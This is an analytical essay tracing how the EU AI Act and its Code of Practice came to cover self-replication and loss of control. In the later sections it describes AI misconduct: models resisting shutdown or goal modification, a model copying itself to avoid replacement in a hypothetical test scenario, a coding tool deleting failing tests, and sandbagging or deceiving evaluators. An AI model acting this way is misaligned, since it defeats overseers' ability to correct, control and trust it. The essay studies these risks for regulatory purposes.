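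An earlier draft of the Act also shares the verb "devote" with the G7 code. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy of the negotiating text that an Austrian law firm circulated, dates from 21 January 2024. In it, the future Recital 110 is numbered 60m and refers to the need to "devote attention" to the listed risks. The wording later became "pay attention".

The draft also labels each passage by its origin, such as "Commission Proposal" or "EP Mandate", for the European Parliament's position. Recital 60m is labelled "GSC", for the General Secretariat of the Council, the civil servants who work for the member states' governments. This label is the closest thing to a named author in the documents. But nearly all the recitals on general-purpose models carry it, including those on copyright, so it shows how a whole block of text entered the file but doesn't identify who chose the G7's list.

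| Date | Document | Wording | Added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's system card | "autonomously replicate and acquire resources" | Starting point |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | "capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Drops acquiring resources and the negative result |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second version | The same | Adds "where relevant" |
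| 30 October 2023 | G7 code | "models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Changes "capacity" to "risks"; adds training other models |
| 21 January 2024 | Recital 60m in the draft from Schönherr | The same | Drops "as appropriate" |
| June 2024 | Recital 110, European Commission edition | The same | No further change |

The EU's drafters did alter other items. They cut the reminder that hacking tools can also be useful for defence and a reference to "non-state actors" who might seek weapons. They also lost the word "which" from the item on hacking, leaving the ungrammatical "the ways in vulnerability discovery". These changes suggest that they quickly edited somebody else's list, and there is no sign that anyone reconsidered the item on self-replication.

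### The phrase from Bletchley

The G7 code contains nothing about control or alignment. The drafters took those words from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, which hosted this first summit at Bletchley Park. Fourteen consecutive words of the declaration also appear in Recital 110.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 |
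|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "Substantial risks may arise from" | "the need to pay attention to risks from" |
| The risk | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | The same fourteen words |
| Explanation | Capabilities are "not fully understood" and so "hard to predict" | None |
| Severity | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious consequences to public health and safety" |

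Alignment with human intent means, roughly, that a system does what people meant it to do. A problem of control relating to alignment could be a model that resists shutdown, or a customer service bot that keeps granting refunds because its instructions were badly worded. Governments could therefore accept the phrase without believing in machines that seek control, which may have made it easier for countries as different as China and the United States to agree to it. Fortune (2023), which singled out the words on human intent on the day of the summit, described the declaration as a "snapshot" of what the countries then understood about AI's promises and risks.

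Officials who paraphrased the phrase tended to make it sound more like a description of a runaway machine. A UK government press release shortened it to "unintended issues of control" of frontier AI, leaving out the words about human intent. The European Commission's Q&A on the law, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, has "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". The Commission's staff cite Recital 110 for this, but the recital mentions autonomy in a different sentence, as one of about a dozen factors that influence systemic risk.

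The declaration may also have influenced the articles of the Act. It describes frontier AI in terms of models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64), which Hacker and colleagues set out, contains the same phrase. However, a match of three ordinary words is much weaker evidence than a match of fourteen. The EU was still negotiating the Act when it signed the declaration, so any borrowing could have gone in either direction.

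The control phrase almost certainly passed from the declaration to the recital, because the recital credits other people's work. The drafters must have added it in the 81 days between the declaration and the January draft. The EU's institutions reached their political agreement on the Act in the middle of that period, in December 2023, but the draft does not show whether the negotiators had this sentence in front of them at the time.

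### What "international approaches" admits

The drafters acknowledged that they had taken the list from elsewhere by writing that "international approaches have so far identified" a need to pay attention to self-replication and problems of control. They did not name the documents, give any evidence, or claim that the EU had investigated these issues and found them to be a danger. The words "so far" allow for later additions to the list.

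The EU takes part in the G7 and is listed as a participant in the declaration. EU officials had therefore helped to agree two international texts that EU legislators could then treat as an outside authority. There is nothing improper about this, and governments often sign declarations so that their laws will resemble each other. But a reader could easily mistake the recital for a report of independent findings, although the G7 code and the declaration contain only agreed wording about self-replication and control.

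The belief behind the recital is therefore informal. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. The original proposal could not have supplied evidence for a sentence drawn from documents that appeared two and a half years later.

### Companies agreed to the wording first

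OpenAI and the other companies that signed the July 2023 commitments accepted the item on self-replication six months before it appeared in the January draft and more than a year before the Act entered into force. In the same text, they said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. So they expected laws on these subjects and, at least on paper, did not object to including self-replication.

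The drafters had a ready-made text that had already passed through the companies and the G7. This complicates the view that frightened politicians forced an exotic idea on a reluctant industry, and makes it less likely that films or open letters directly influenced this part of the recital. The letters could still have mattered earlier, by making officials in Washington want such a list.

The commitments are in the companies' name, but the White House published them. No public record shows who proposed which risk, so the companies may not have written the item on self-replication. Agreeing to it also required little of them. They promised to pay attention to self-replication in models more powerful than any on the market, at a time when the leading model had just failed a test of its ability to self-replicate. The text is consistent with a company signing out of real concern or because the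 promise was easy to make.

The companies' July commitments also covered only part of what ended up in the recital. They contain no equivalent of the Bletchley phrase about control, and "training other models" first appeared in the G7 code.

### What a recital can do

A recital explains an EU law and guides its interpretation but imposes no duty by itself. *Catastrophic Liability*, an article on legal responsibility for harm from frontier models, calls the Act's recitals "nonbinding but clarifying". Courts can use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, but they will not let it override a clear one.

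Recitals have many unclear articles to clarify. Christoph Winter, the editor of a new legal commentary on this part of the Act, says that many of its most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law as a flexible legal category instead of resolving it.

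*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) shows how lawyers can use Recital 110. ESM3 is a biology model trained on proteins instead of ordinary language, and it is unclear whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models cover it. The article cites the recital's wording on lowering barriers to weapons development. It argues that if the legislators were worried about biological weapons, they can't have meant to exclude biological models just because these don't produce human language. The recital strengthens the case for covering ESM3 but does not settle the question.

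Recital 110 could also help the Commission enforce the Act against a company that ignores self-replication. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help with weapons and hacking, but not whether it can copy itself to another server. The Commission could not fine the company for breaching a recital, so it would have to argue that the company had broken Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the company might reply that nobody could have foreseen a model copying itself. The Commission could then cite the recital to show that the legislators had foreseen it.

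Recital 110 may matter even earlier, when the Commission decides which models the strictest rules cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that high capability alone should not bring a model under those rules, because even one of the most advanced models might have near-perfect safeguards and pose no systemic risk. If they are right, companies and regulators will have to argue about which risks a particular model poses, and the recital contains the Act's fullest list of those risks.

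### Does the Act avoid alignment and control?

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) argues that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety but "stops short of engaging with" its more fundamental concepts, such as alignment, control and corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown). She quotes Recital 110 in support, but her quotation ends just before the sentence that mentions both control and alignment with human intent.

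The recital mentions alignment and control without defining either, and it does not mention corrigibility. The binding duties, in Article 55, are more general still. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattacks. None of these duties mentions alignment, control or self-replication.

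General duties can still cover specific dangers. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so a model that copied itself out of a laboratory before release could fall under it. General wording is also less likely to become outdated than a list. The disadvantage is that a company first decides which risks to assess, and the article contains no instruction to consider control. The Code of Practice later added one for companies that sign it.

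Khutsishvili also objects that legislators assumed a causal link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating it. The history of Recital 110 supports her. The recital lists autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence risk but does not explain how, and its list of dangers came from texts that offered no demonstration either. The assumption may still be right. After the Act became law, Pan and colleagues published results showing that self-replication became more common as models became more capable in general, which is the pattern the recital presupposes.

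The Act deals with human control more concretely in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them. But whether the rules apply depends on what a system is for, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk. In June 2026 the EU also postponed the high-risk rules, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028.

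## How the EU settled on training compute

The AI Act requires a provider to assess systemic risks only if its model belongs to the strictest class. Models usually fall into that class because of their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such test and almost no duties for the makers of models. The threshold of 10^25 operations was agreed in closed negotiations at the end of 2023, in which governments, Parliament and companies argued mostly about whether models should face binding rules at all.

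### A law about uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, set strict conditions for high-risk ones and left most of the rest alone. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the deal, the Commission expected 5–15% of applications to count as high-risk. It had in mind narrow models, such as image classifiers. If a firm built a high-risk product on somebody else's model, the firm would have had the legal duties and the model's supplier would only have had to cooperate.

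The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council, began drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. Their 2021 draft under Slovenia's presidency excluded it, but the French presidency added a separate title on it in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. Kutterer thinks this deferral avoided a clash between governments. Providers could still avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

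OpenAI had lobbied EU officials on this question. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had sent them a white paper in September 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The Council's exemption suited OpenAI's position, but no published document shows that the white paper led to it. The argument was about who should be responsible for a customer's use of a model, and it did not address models acting on their own.

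### Twelve MEPs answer the call for a pause

On 17 April 2023, less than a month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the MEPs in charge of the Act published a reply, the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported. The twelve signatories of *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) came from five political groups and included the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei.

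The MEPs shared "some of the concerns" in the open letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", although the letter's main demand was a halt to training. They promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" rather than asking for a halt. "Foundation models" was the usual term in 2023 for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

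The best evidence that an open letter influenced the Act is that the people about to write Parliament's text cited the letter when explaining what they intended to write. But they also cited the public's sudden access to powerful AI and AI's rapid improvement over the previous year, and the Council had already started to regulate general-purpose AI. So some rules for models would probably have existed without the letter, though perhaps later or in a weaker form.

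The MEPs' belief about control is less clear. They warned of a widening gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it", and asked companies to "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building". They could have meant systems that resist their developers, or companies that release products faster than they can test them. The MEPs also called for a global summit on the development and control of very powerful AI. Britain hosted one that November, though there is no evidence that the MEPs' request led to it. The phrase about control in Recital 110 comes from that summit's declaration.

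### Parliament's rules for every foundation model

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b applied to foundation models of any size. According to Kutterer's summary, providers had to identify and reduce the risks they could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, or to the environment. They had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. They also had to register their models in an EU database, according to *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

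Parliament's text treated compute only as something to report, and no duty depended on whether a training run counted as large. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) quotes a requirement that technical documentation describe the "computing power required", and a provision for a new AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as "a large training run".

Article 28b also listed "corrigibility" among the qualities a foundation model should have. Bas, writing for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which advises governments on extreme risks, kept the word in his proposed text for frontier models. The Act's final articles contain nothing as close to the idea of a model that resists its developers.

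The three institutions opened their trilogue, the closed negotiation on the final text, on the day of Parliament's vote. They put off the hardest subjects, and a Council note of 25 September still listed foundation models among the issues to settle later. After the fourth round on 24 October, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) that the negotiators had agreed to put stricter duties on "high-impact" models, although nobody had defined "high-impact". But according to the official account in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 24 November, the negotiators had explored possible compromises on foundation models and agreed on none.

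### Three governments and two start-ups

In mid-November France and Germany, joined by Italy, opposed the separate tier for high-impact models that Spain, then holding the Council presidency, had proposed. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* summarizes the joint paper in which the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. Kelly's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* dates the agreement to 20 November and quotes its phrase for this arrangement, "mandatory self regulation".

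The governments most hostile to binding rules modelled their code on the G7's work on AI. The G7's code of conduct, published three weeks earlier, was the source of the list of risks in Recital 110, which includes self-replication. The list may have been easy to include in a compromise text because these governments had endorsed the process that produced it.

Critics attributed the governments' position to lobbying by Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, and Mistral, a French one backed by the former digital minister Cédric O. *La politica dell'intelligenza artificiale general purpose* (Corsi and d'Albergo, 2024) cites a statement by civil society groups and an Italian newspaper column that both made this claim. The accusation comes from opponents, but it is plausible because a former minister would have government contacts and the governments' position matched the companies' interests.

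Larger companies also objected. In a lobbying paper that October, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on a model's overall capabilities. On 23 November the trade association DigitalEurope (2023) said that the concept of high-impact models "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

Other businesses wanted the rules. The European Digital SME Alliance, a network of about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, feared that weak rules for the biggest models would leave the firms building products on them to pay for compliance, Corsi and d'Albergo report. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that dropping foundation models from the law would be "regarded as a historic failure", according to Bareis in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*.

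### The Presidency note of 28 November

On the day of the experts' letter, the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise text, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The presidency wanted a mandate for the final round of negotiations, due to start on 6 December. The text contains nearly all the mechanisms of the final Act, including the separate class of models with systemic risk.

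It defines such a model as one with high-impact capabilities, which may "raise systemic risks" because its "outputs may not be known and understood" when developers build and release it. The closest thing in the note to a belief about how models behave is this idea that they can be unpredictable. An unforeseen output could be a plan to avoid shutdown, but it could also be a wrong dosage or an insult.

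The reasoning is also incomplete. Developers can't predict all the outputs of small models either, so unpredictability alone does not distinguish the largest ones. The note omits a reasonable premise, which is that an unforeseen output matters more when the model is very capable.

The note defines systemic risk as a potential "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole". It also includes risks to national security, public policy and public health. None of its definitions mentions control, autonomy or self-replication, and Parliament's word "corrigibility" no longer appears.

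A model would be presumed to belong to the class if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or was available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users established in the Union. Kutterer finds further borrowings from platform law. The two tiers resemble those of the Digital Services Act, and a provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act. The drafters seem to have started from rules for large companies with many customers and added a compute threshold.

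### What changed in the final text

The last round began on 6 December and took more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. The negotiators settled the rules on models in the first session, which ended on the afternoon of 7 December. That day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cited a news report that the threshold was now 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the Presidency's note.

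| | Presidency note, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users | Enough to trigger a presumption of systemic risk | One criterion when the Commission designates a model |
| Stated reason for concern | Outputs "may not be known and understood" | Dropped from the definitions |
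| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Products, capital and services, society, national security, public policy, public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Criteria for designating other models | Parameters or data, cost of training, benchmarks | Also compute, types of input and output, autonomy, access to tools, business users and end-users |

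Article 3(65) also retains a reference to a model's reach in the market. In March 2025, MEPs who had negotiated the Act reminded the Commission in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that a model can present systemic risk through its capabilities or through its "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

Of the additions in Annex XIII, only autonomy and access to tools bear on AI agency. Carey takes autonomy to mean that a model can perform new tasks without further training and can work with other tools. On this reading, autonomy measures versatility, and a model could score highly without ever resisting an instruction. Carey also points out that the annex gives no guidance on how to weigh the criteria against each other.

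The drafters probably added the wording on control between 28 November and 7 December, unless they already had it in a separate draft that has not become public. Kutterer worked from a compromise text that the Spanish presidency distributed on 7 December. Its recital referred to problems of control and to models that replicate or train other models, and listed autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence risk. The note of 28 November has none of this. The wording was therefore written before the negotiators finished, though they had little time to discuss it.

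### Why compute stood in for danger

The case for a compute threshold is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. Bas supports the first claim by citing research that found a strong correlation between training compute and performance. He adds that compute is easy to measure and monitor. A provider can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for safety.

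A numerical compute threshold also addressed DigitalEurope's complaint that nobody could measure "high-impact". Google suggested using performance instead, which would have been closer to what legislators cared about but required agreement on which tests to use. Kutterer describes the benchmarks available at the time as numerous, costly to run and open to dispute.

It is uncertain who first proposed compute to the negotiators. Kutterer credits the "Center for AI Governance", but the footnote cites a study of how training compute has grown over time, which is weak support. Kutterer also quotes a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, which suggested that "one simple approach" would be to assume that any model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 operations could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the same figure, and the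 Presidency's note followed a month later. The matching figure suggests that the idea came from AI governance researchers, perhaps by way of Washington. The Commission also guided the compromise, but its proposals were not public when Kutterer wrote.

Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer. Bas wanted 10^24, which seven models then exceeded. The only official reason on record for the final number is that it would capture the frontier models of the day. A Commission official gave this reason to journalists after the deal but would not say whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini was among those models (*EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*). So officials seem to have set the threshold just below the most advanced models, without working out how much compute makes a model dangerous.

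On 9 December, Hacker (2023) wrote in *Statement AI Act Trilogue* that even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too high. To his knowledge, that threshold covered GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models. Carey reports that about 25 models had passed it by 2025.

Supporters of the threshold thought it missed some things that mattered. Bas warned that some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, could be dangerous with much less compute. He expected regulators to lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and to raise it as growing experience with existing models made those models less worrying.

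Bas also wanted independent auditors to look for control-seeking in models above the compute threshold by testing for autonomous replication and deception. They would examine both what a model could do and its propensity to cause extreme harm. The Act kept the threshold, but its requirement to evaluate models does not specify what to test for.

### A worked example

Researchers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

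compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, then about four more operations while the training program calculates how to correct the error. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

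6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

The result is 10% below the Act's threshold, so the law does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. A second company uses the same data for a model with 120 billion parameters:

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25

This model exceeds the threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission. The first company's model would also exceed it if it kept its 100 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Neither model would have come close to the Presidency's threshold of 10^26. The larger one would have needed about 139 trillion tokens to reach it.

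This calculation does not measure agency. The first company could connect its model to a web browser and a payment account and let it run unsupervised overnight, and the training compute would stay the same. Extra training in tool use would count, because Recital 111 includes later improvements in the total, but if that added 5%, the total would be 9.45 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The second company's model might only answer questions in a chat window, yet the Act would presume that it was the more dangerous of the two.

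The Commission could correct this by designating the first model under Annex XIII, whose criteria include autonomy and access to tools. Designation requires a decision about a particular model, while the presumption based on training compute applies automatically.

The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, although Agence Europe's report on the deal and Carey's article both describe it as a speed. The difference matters because a fast computer can train a small model in an afternoon without reaching 10^25 operations, while a slow one could reach that total if it ran long enough.

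### Who won what

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed". It did prevail on the main question, whether the rules would be binding, but the result was more mixed on the details.

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of practice as a way to show compliance; light duties for most models | Self-regulation in place of law; companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
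| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | A threshold that probably spared their models at the time; exemptions for open-source models | Copyright duties and a public summary of training data apply to them too |
| OpenAI | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models | GPT-4 was the clearest case for the strictest class |
| Google | Benchmarks count as evidence; providers can contest their classification | Compute alone triggers the presumption |
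| Parliament | Binding rules for models | Duties to reduce risks for every foundation model, with independent experts involved |

The start-ups would have gained even if the negotiators had not given in to them, because a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would have spared most European companies anyway. And if the three governments had dictated the number, they would hardly have accepted a cut from 10^26 to 10^25, which made the rules stricter.

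The reported disputes were about scope, cost and liability, not the wording on control. Companies and governments had good reason to focus on the binding articles.

### A term that different camps could accept

Corsi and d'Albergo explain the compromise through the term "systemic risk", which the negotiators introduced during the trilogue. In their view, the term gave the parties a shared description of the problem that let them reconcile commercial interests with fears about what AI might do to democracy. They think it drew its meaning mainly from the fear of disinformation and manipulated elections. They regard self-replication and loss of control as more radical fears, which they associate with a general AI that does not exist yet.

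Their account explains why the term was useful. People worried about elections, pandemics or runaway models could all accept it. But they relied on legal texts and academic literature as a stand-in for public debate. These sources can show that the term suited several groups, but not that any of the negotiators chose it for that reason.

The Presidency's note also fits poorly with their emphasis on democracy. Eight days before the last round of talks, its definition of systemic risk mentioned capital, services and national security, but neither democracy nor fundamental rights. The only mention of democratic processes was in a draft recital about online platforms. The parties added fundamental rights to the definition later, presumably to satisfy Parliament, which had demanded their protection since June. They started with the category and then added the dangers they cared about.

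### Carey's objection and a reply

Carey thinks this flexibility is a defect. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition shifts as those models improve. The compute threshold is based on past models and does not indicate which harms to expect. Carey calls such rules empty formulas, a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because they give the impression of a decision while postponing it. On this view, legislators did not know what the models might do and turned their ignorance into a legal category. The Presidency came close to admitting this ignorance when it referred to outputs that "may not be known and understood", a phrase Carey does not discuss.

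A law based on uncertain science can also go wrong. Carey recounts the case of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the large fish left a smaller genetic stock for breeding large fish. A compute threshold could fail in the same way. A model below it could pose a systemic risk if a company built it into critical infrastructure. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which does not increase its training compute.

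The best reply is that the threshold only decides which models somebody has to examine. A government can order inspections of all heavy lorries because they do more damage when their brakes fail, without believing that weight causes the failure. The Act also allows for mistakes in both directions, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold or move it, and a provider can argue that its model is harmless. Before Carey's article, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter described definitions of this kind as a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They suspect that flexibility finally persuaded the legislators. If legislators had waited until they could list the harms exactly, they would have had no rules for models in 2024.

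This reply defends the threshold convincingly, and Carey agrees that general-purpose models need regulation. But it does not answer his other complaint, that the Act lets companies help decide what counts as a systemic risk. A lorry inspector already knows to check the brakes, whereas the Act largely leaves a code of practice to specify which dangers the provider of a frontier model must look for. The Presidency's note would have required the providers of the riskiest models to help the Commission get that code written.

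## How the EU Code of Practice came to require work on loss of control

The AI Act's binding articles do not list the systemic risks that providers must assess, so the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, had to list them. France, Germany and Italy, the governments most opposed to strict rules, had wanted codes of this kind, and so helped to create the document that turned the EU's concern about uncontrollable models into a detailed set of tasks.

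### From a recital to a definition

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four "specified systemic risks": loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs the chapter must work on all four for each of its models with systemic risk, even if it thinks one of them is far-fetched.

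Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They write that it might come from deception, power-seeking, resistance to goal modification, self-replication, self-improvement, a model's reasoning about itself, misalignment with human intentions or values, or a model building or improving other AI on its own.

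The chapter cites Recital 110 as a basis for its list of specified risks, and the wording supports this. The definition of loss of control combines two items that were separate in the recital: the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment, and the G7's item on models that copy themselves or train others. It also adds ideas missing from the recital, including power-seeking, which was part of the test of GPT-4 but not of the White House's later list.

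Taken alone, the first half of the definition would cover a hospital whose staff have forgotten how to run the wards without software. But every source listed in the second half is a property of the model. The third draft had also mentioned technical failures, people who deliberately modify a model, and attempts to bypass safeguards. The drafters left these out of the final definition and gave no reason. The final version is closer to a description of control-seeking, though it presents this only as one way people "may" lose control.

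### Three drafts and a final text

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, included loss of control in a list of six systemic risks before the drafters had published any criteria for the list. In a box of open questions, the drafters asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by the same team five weeks later, supplied the criteria and said that they had been used to draw up the list. Some concern the harm, such as how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The practical criteria are that major international frameworks should already recognise the risk and that companies or scientists should have shown they can assess at least some aspects of it.

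The test of international recognition is partly circular. The drafters' first example of a framework was the G7 code, the source of the list in Recital 110. Their second was an interim international report on AI safety, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, was also one of the Code's drafters. Such recognition shows that an idea had spread to several documents, which is weaker evidence than several groups having examined it separately. The other practical test favoured risks that AI companies had already studied. Self-replication passed easily because OpenAI had commissioned an evaluation of it in 2023.

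| | Compulsory risks | Loss of control | Discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | One line about "powerful autonomous" models | Compulsory | Companies "may" add privacy and surveillance |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five: automated AI research becomes part of loss of control | Renamed "loss of human oversight"; adds evading oversight and a tendency to "deceive" | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Companies must consider them |
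| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four: discrimination removed | Old name restored; adds self-replication and resistance to goal modification | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Defined as losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model; adds power-seeking | Companies must draw on it when listing possible risks, then decide whether it is systemic | The same |

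The name "loss of human oversight" lasted less than three months. It would have directed attention to what people do, but the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the original label, "loss of control", explaining that respondents had found it clearer.

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for models, was not sure that the list belonged in the Code. In a box inserted into the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" is a legal term that must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign. It suggested that the list might fit better in its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

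Outside researchers did not agree that loss of control had to count as one of the Act's systemic risks. A 2024 survey of experts on mitigations, led by Risto Uuk, sorted those risks into four groups that did not include loss of control. A taxonomy of systemic risks, also led by Uuk that year, did include it. The Act's text allowed either approach, so including loss of control in the Code was the drafters' choice.

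### What the list of propensities assumes

The first draft of the Code listed seven "dangerous model propensities". The drafters soon dropped the word "dangerous", and by July 2025 the list had grown to ten. Companies use the list as a set of possible causes when they look for systemic risks.

| Propensity | What it assumes about a model |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | It can do something other than what people meant, as when a coding tool told to make all the tests pass deletes the ones that fail |
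| Misalignment with human values | It can follow an instruction exactly and still disregard something people care about, such as privacy |
| Tendency to use its capabilities in harmful ways | It may manipulate or deceive people, perhaps without anyone asking it to |
| Tendency to "hallucinate", misinform or obscure sources | Its output can be false or impossible to trace, whether or not it has any goal |
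| Discriminatory bias | It has learned patterns that lead it to treat some groups worse than others |
| Lack of reliability | It can do a job well once and badly the next time |
| Lawlessness | It acts, and one can compare its actions with those of a person who has legal duties in the same position |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification or "power-seeking" | It keeps a goal beyond the task in hand, and may act to protect that goal or to gain resources and influence |
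| "Colluding" with other AI | Several models can work together in ways that people do not want |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI | Several models can get in each other's way even if each does what its user wants |

Only the item on goals and power explicitly describes seeking control, though collusion and deception may also involve it. Bias, unreliability and false statements do not require a lasting goal, and a program from the 1990s could have had all three. The list therefore combines ordinary defects with behavior that in 2023 was known mostly from theory and films.

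The drafters seem to have been wary of describing models as if they were people. The final text still has quotation marks around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", and the second draft also had them around "deceive". The final glossary instead defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that will "systematically produce false beliefs in others", so a company can test for it without deciding whether a model intends anything.

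The drafters also added "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification" in the third draft. They did not explain why, but a model that resists a criminal's attempt to retrain it is presumably doing what its developer wants.

### One company's path through the Code

Suppose a company in Tallinn has trained a coding model with more than 10^25 operations, and its customers will let the model run for hours on their servers. Before releasing it, the company must adopt a written framework for managing systemic risks. METR, the successor to the team that tested GPT-4 for self-replication, published a sample framework drawn mainly from the Code for an imaginary developer (METR, 2025).

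The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must include loss of control, because that is one of the four specified risks. It must also consider discrimination when it lists the risks that the model could pose, but it may conclude that this risk is not systemic and do no further work on it.

Next, it writes scenarios. In one, a customer tells the model to keep a database available at all times. The model finds a message saying that an engineer will replace it on Friday, and copies itself to a backup server to keep the service running.

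To find out how realistic this is, the company builds a mock network and runs two tests. To measure capability, it tells the model to copy itself, and the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. To measure propensity, it gives the model only the instruction about the database and leaves the message for the model to find. The model copies itself in 1 of 200 attempts. (The numbers in both tests are invented.) The Code also requires some open-ended testing, in case the model does something nobody thought to look for.

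The company must design its tests to minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by "sandbagging", or performing badly on purpose. This requirement is based on the assumption that a model might deceive the people in charge of it, and it applies to every systemic risk the company tests for, not only loss of control. When the company checks whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, it must therefore allow for the possibility that the model is hiding what it can do.

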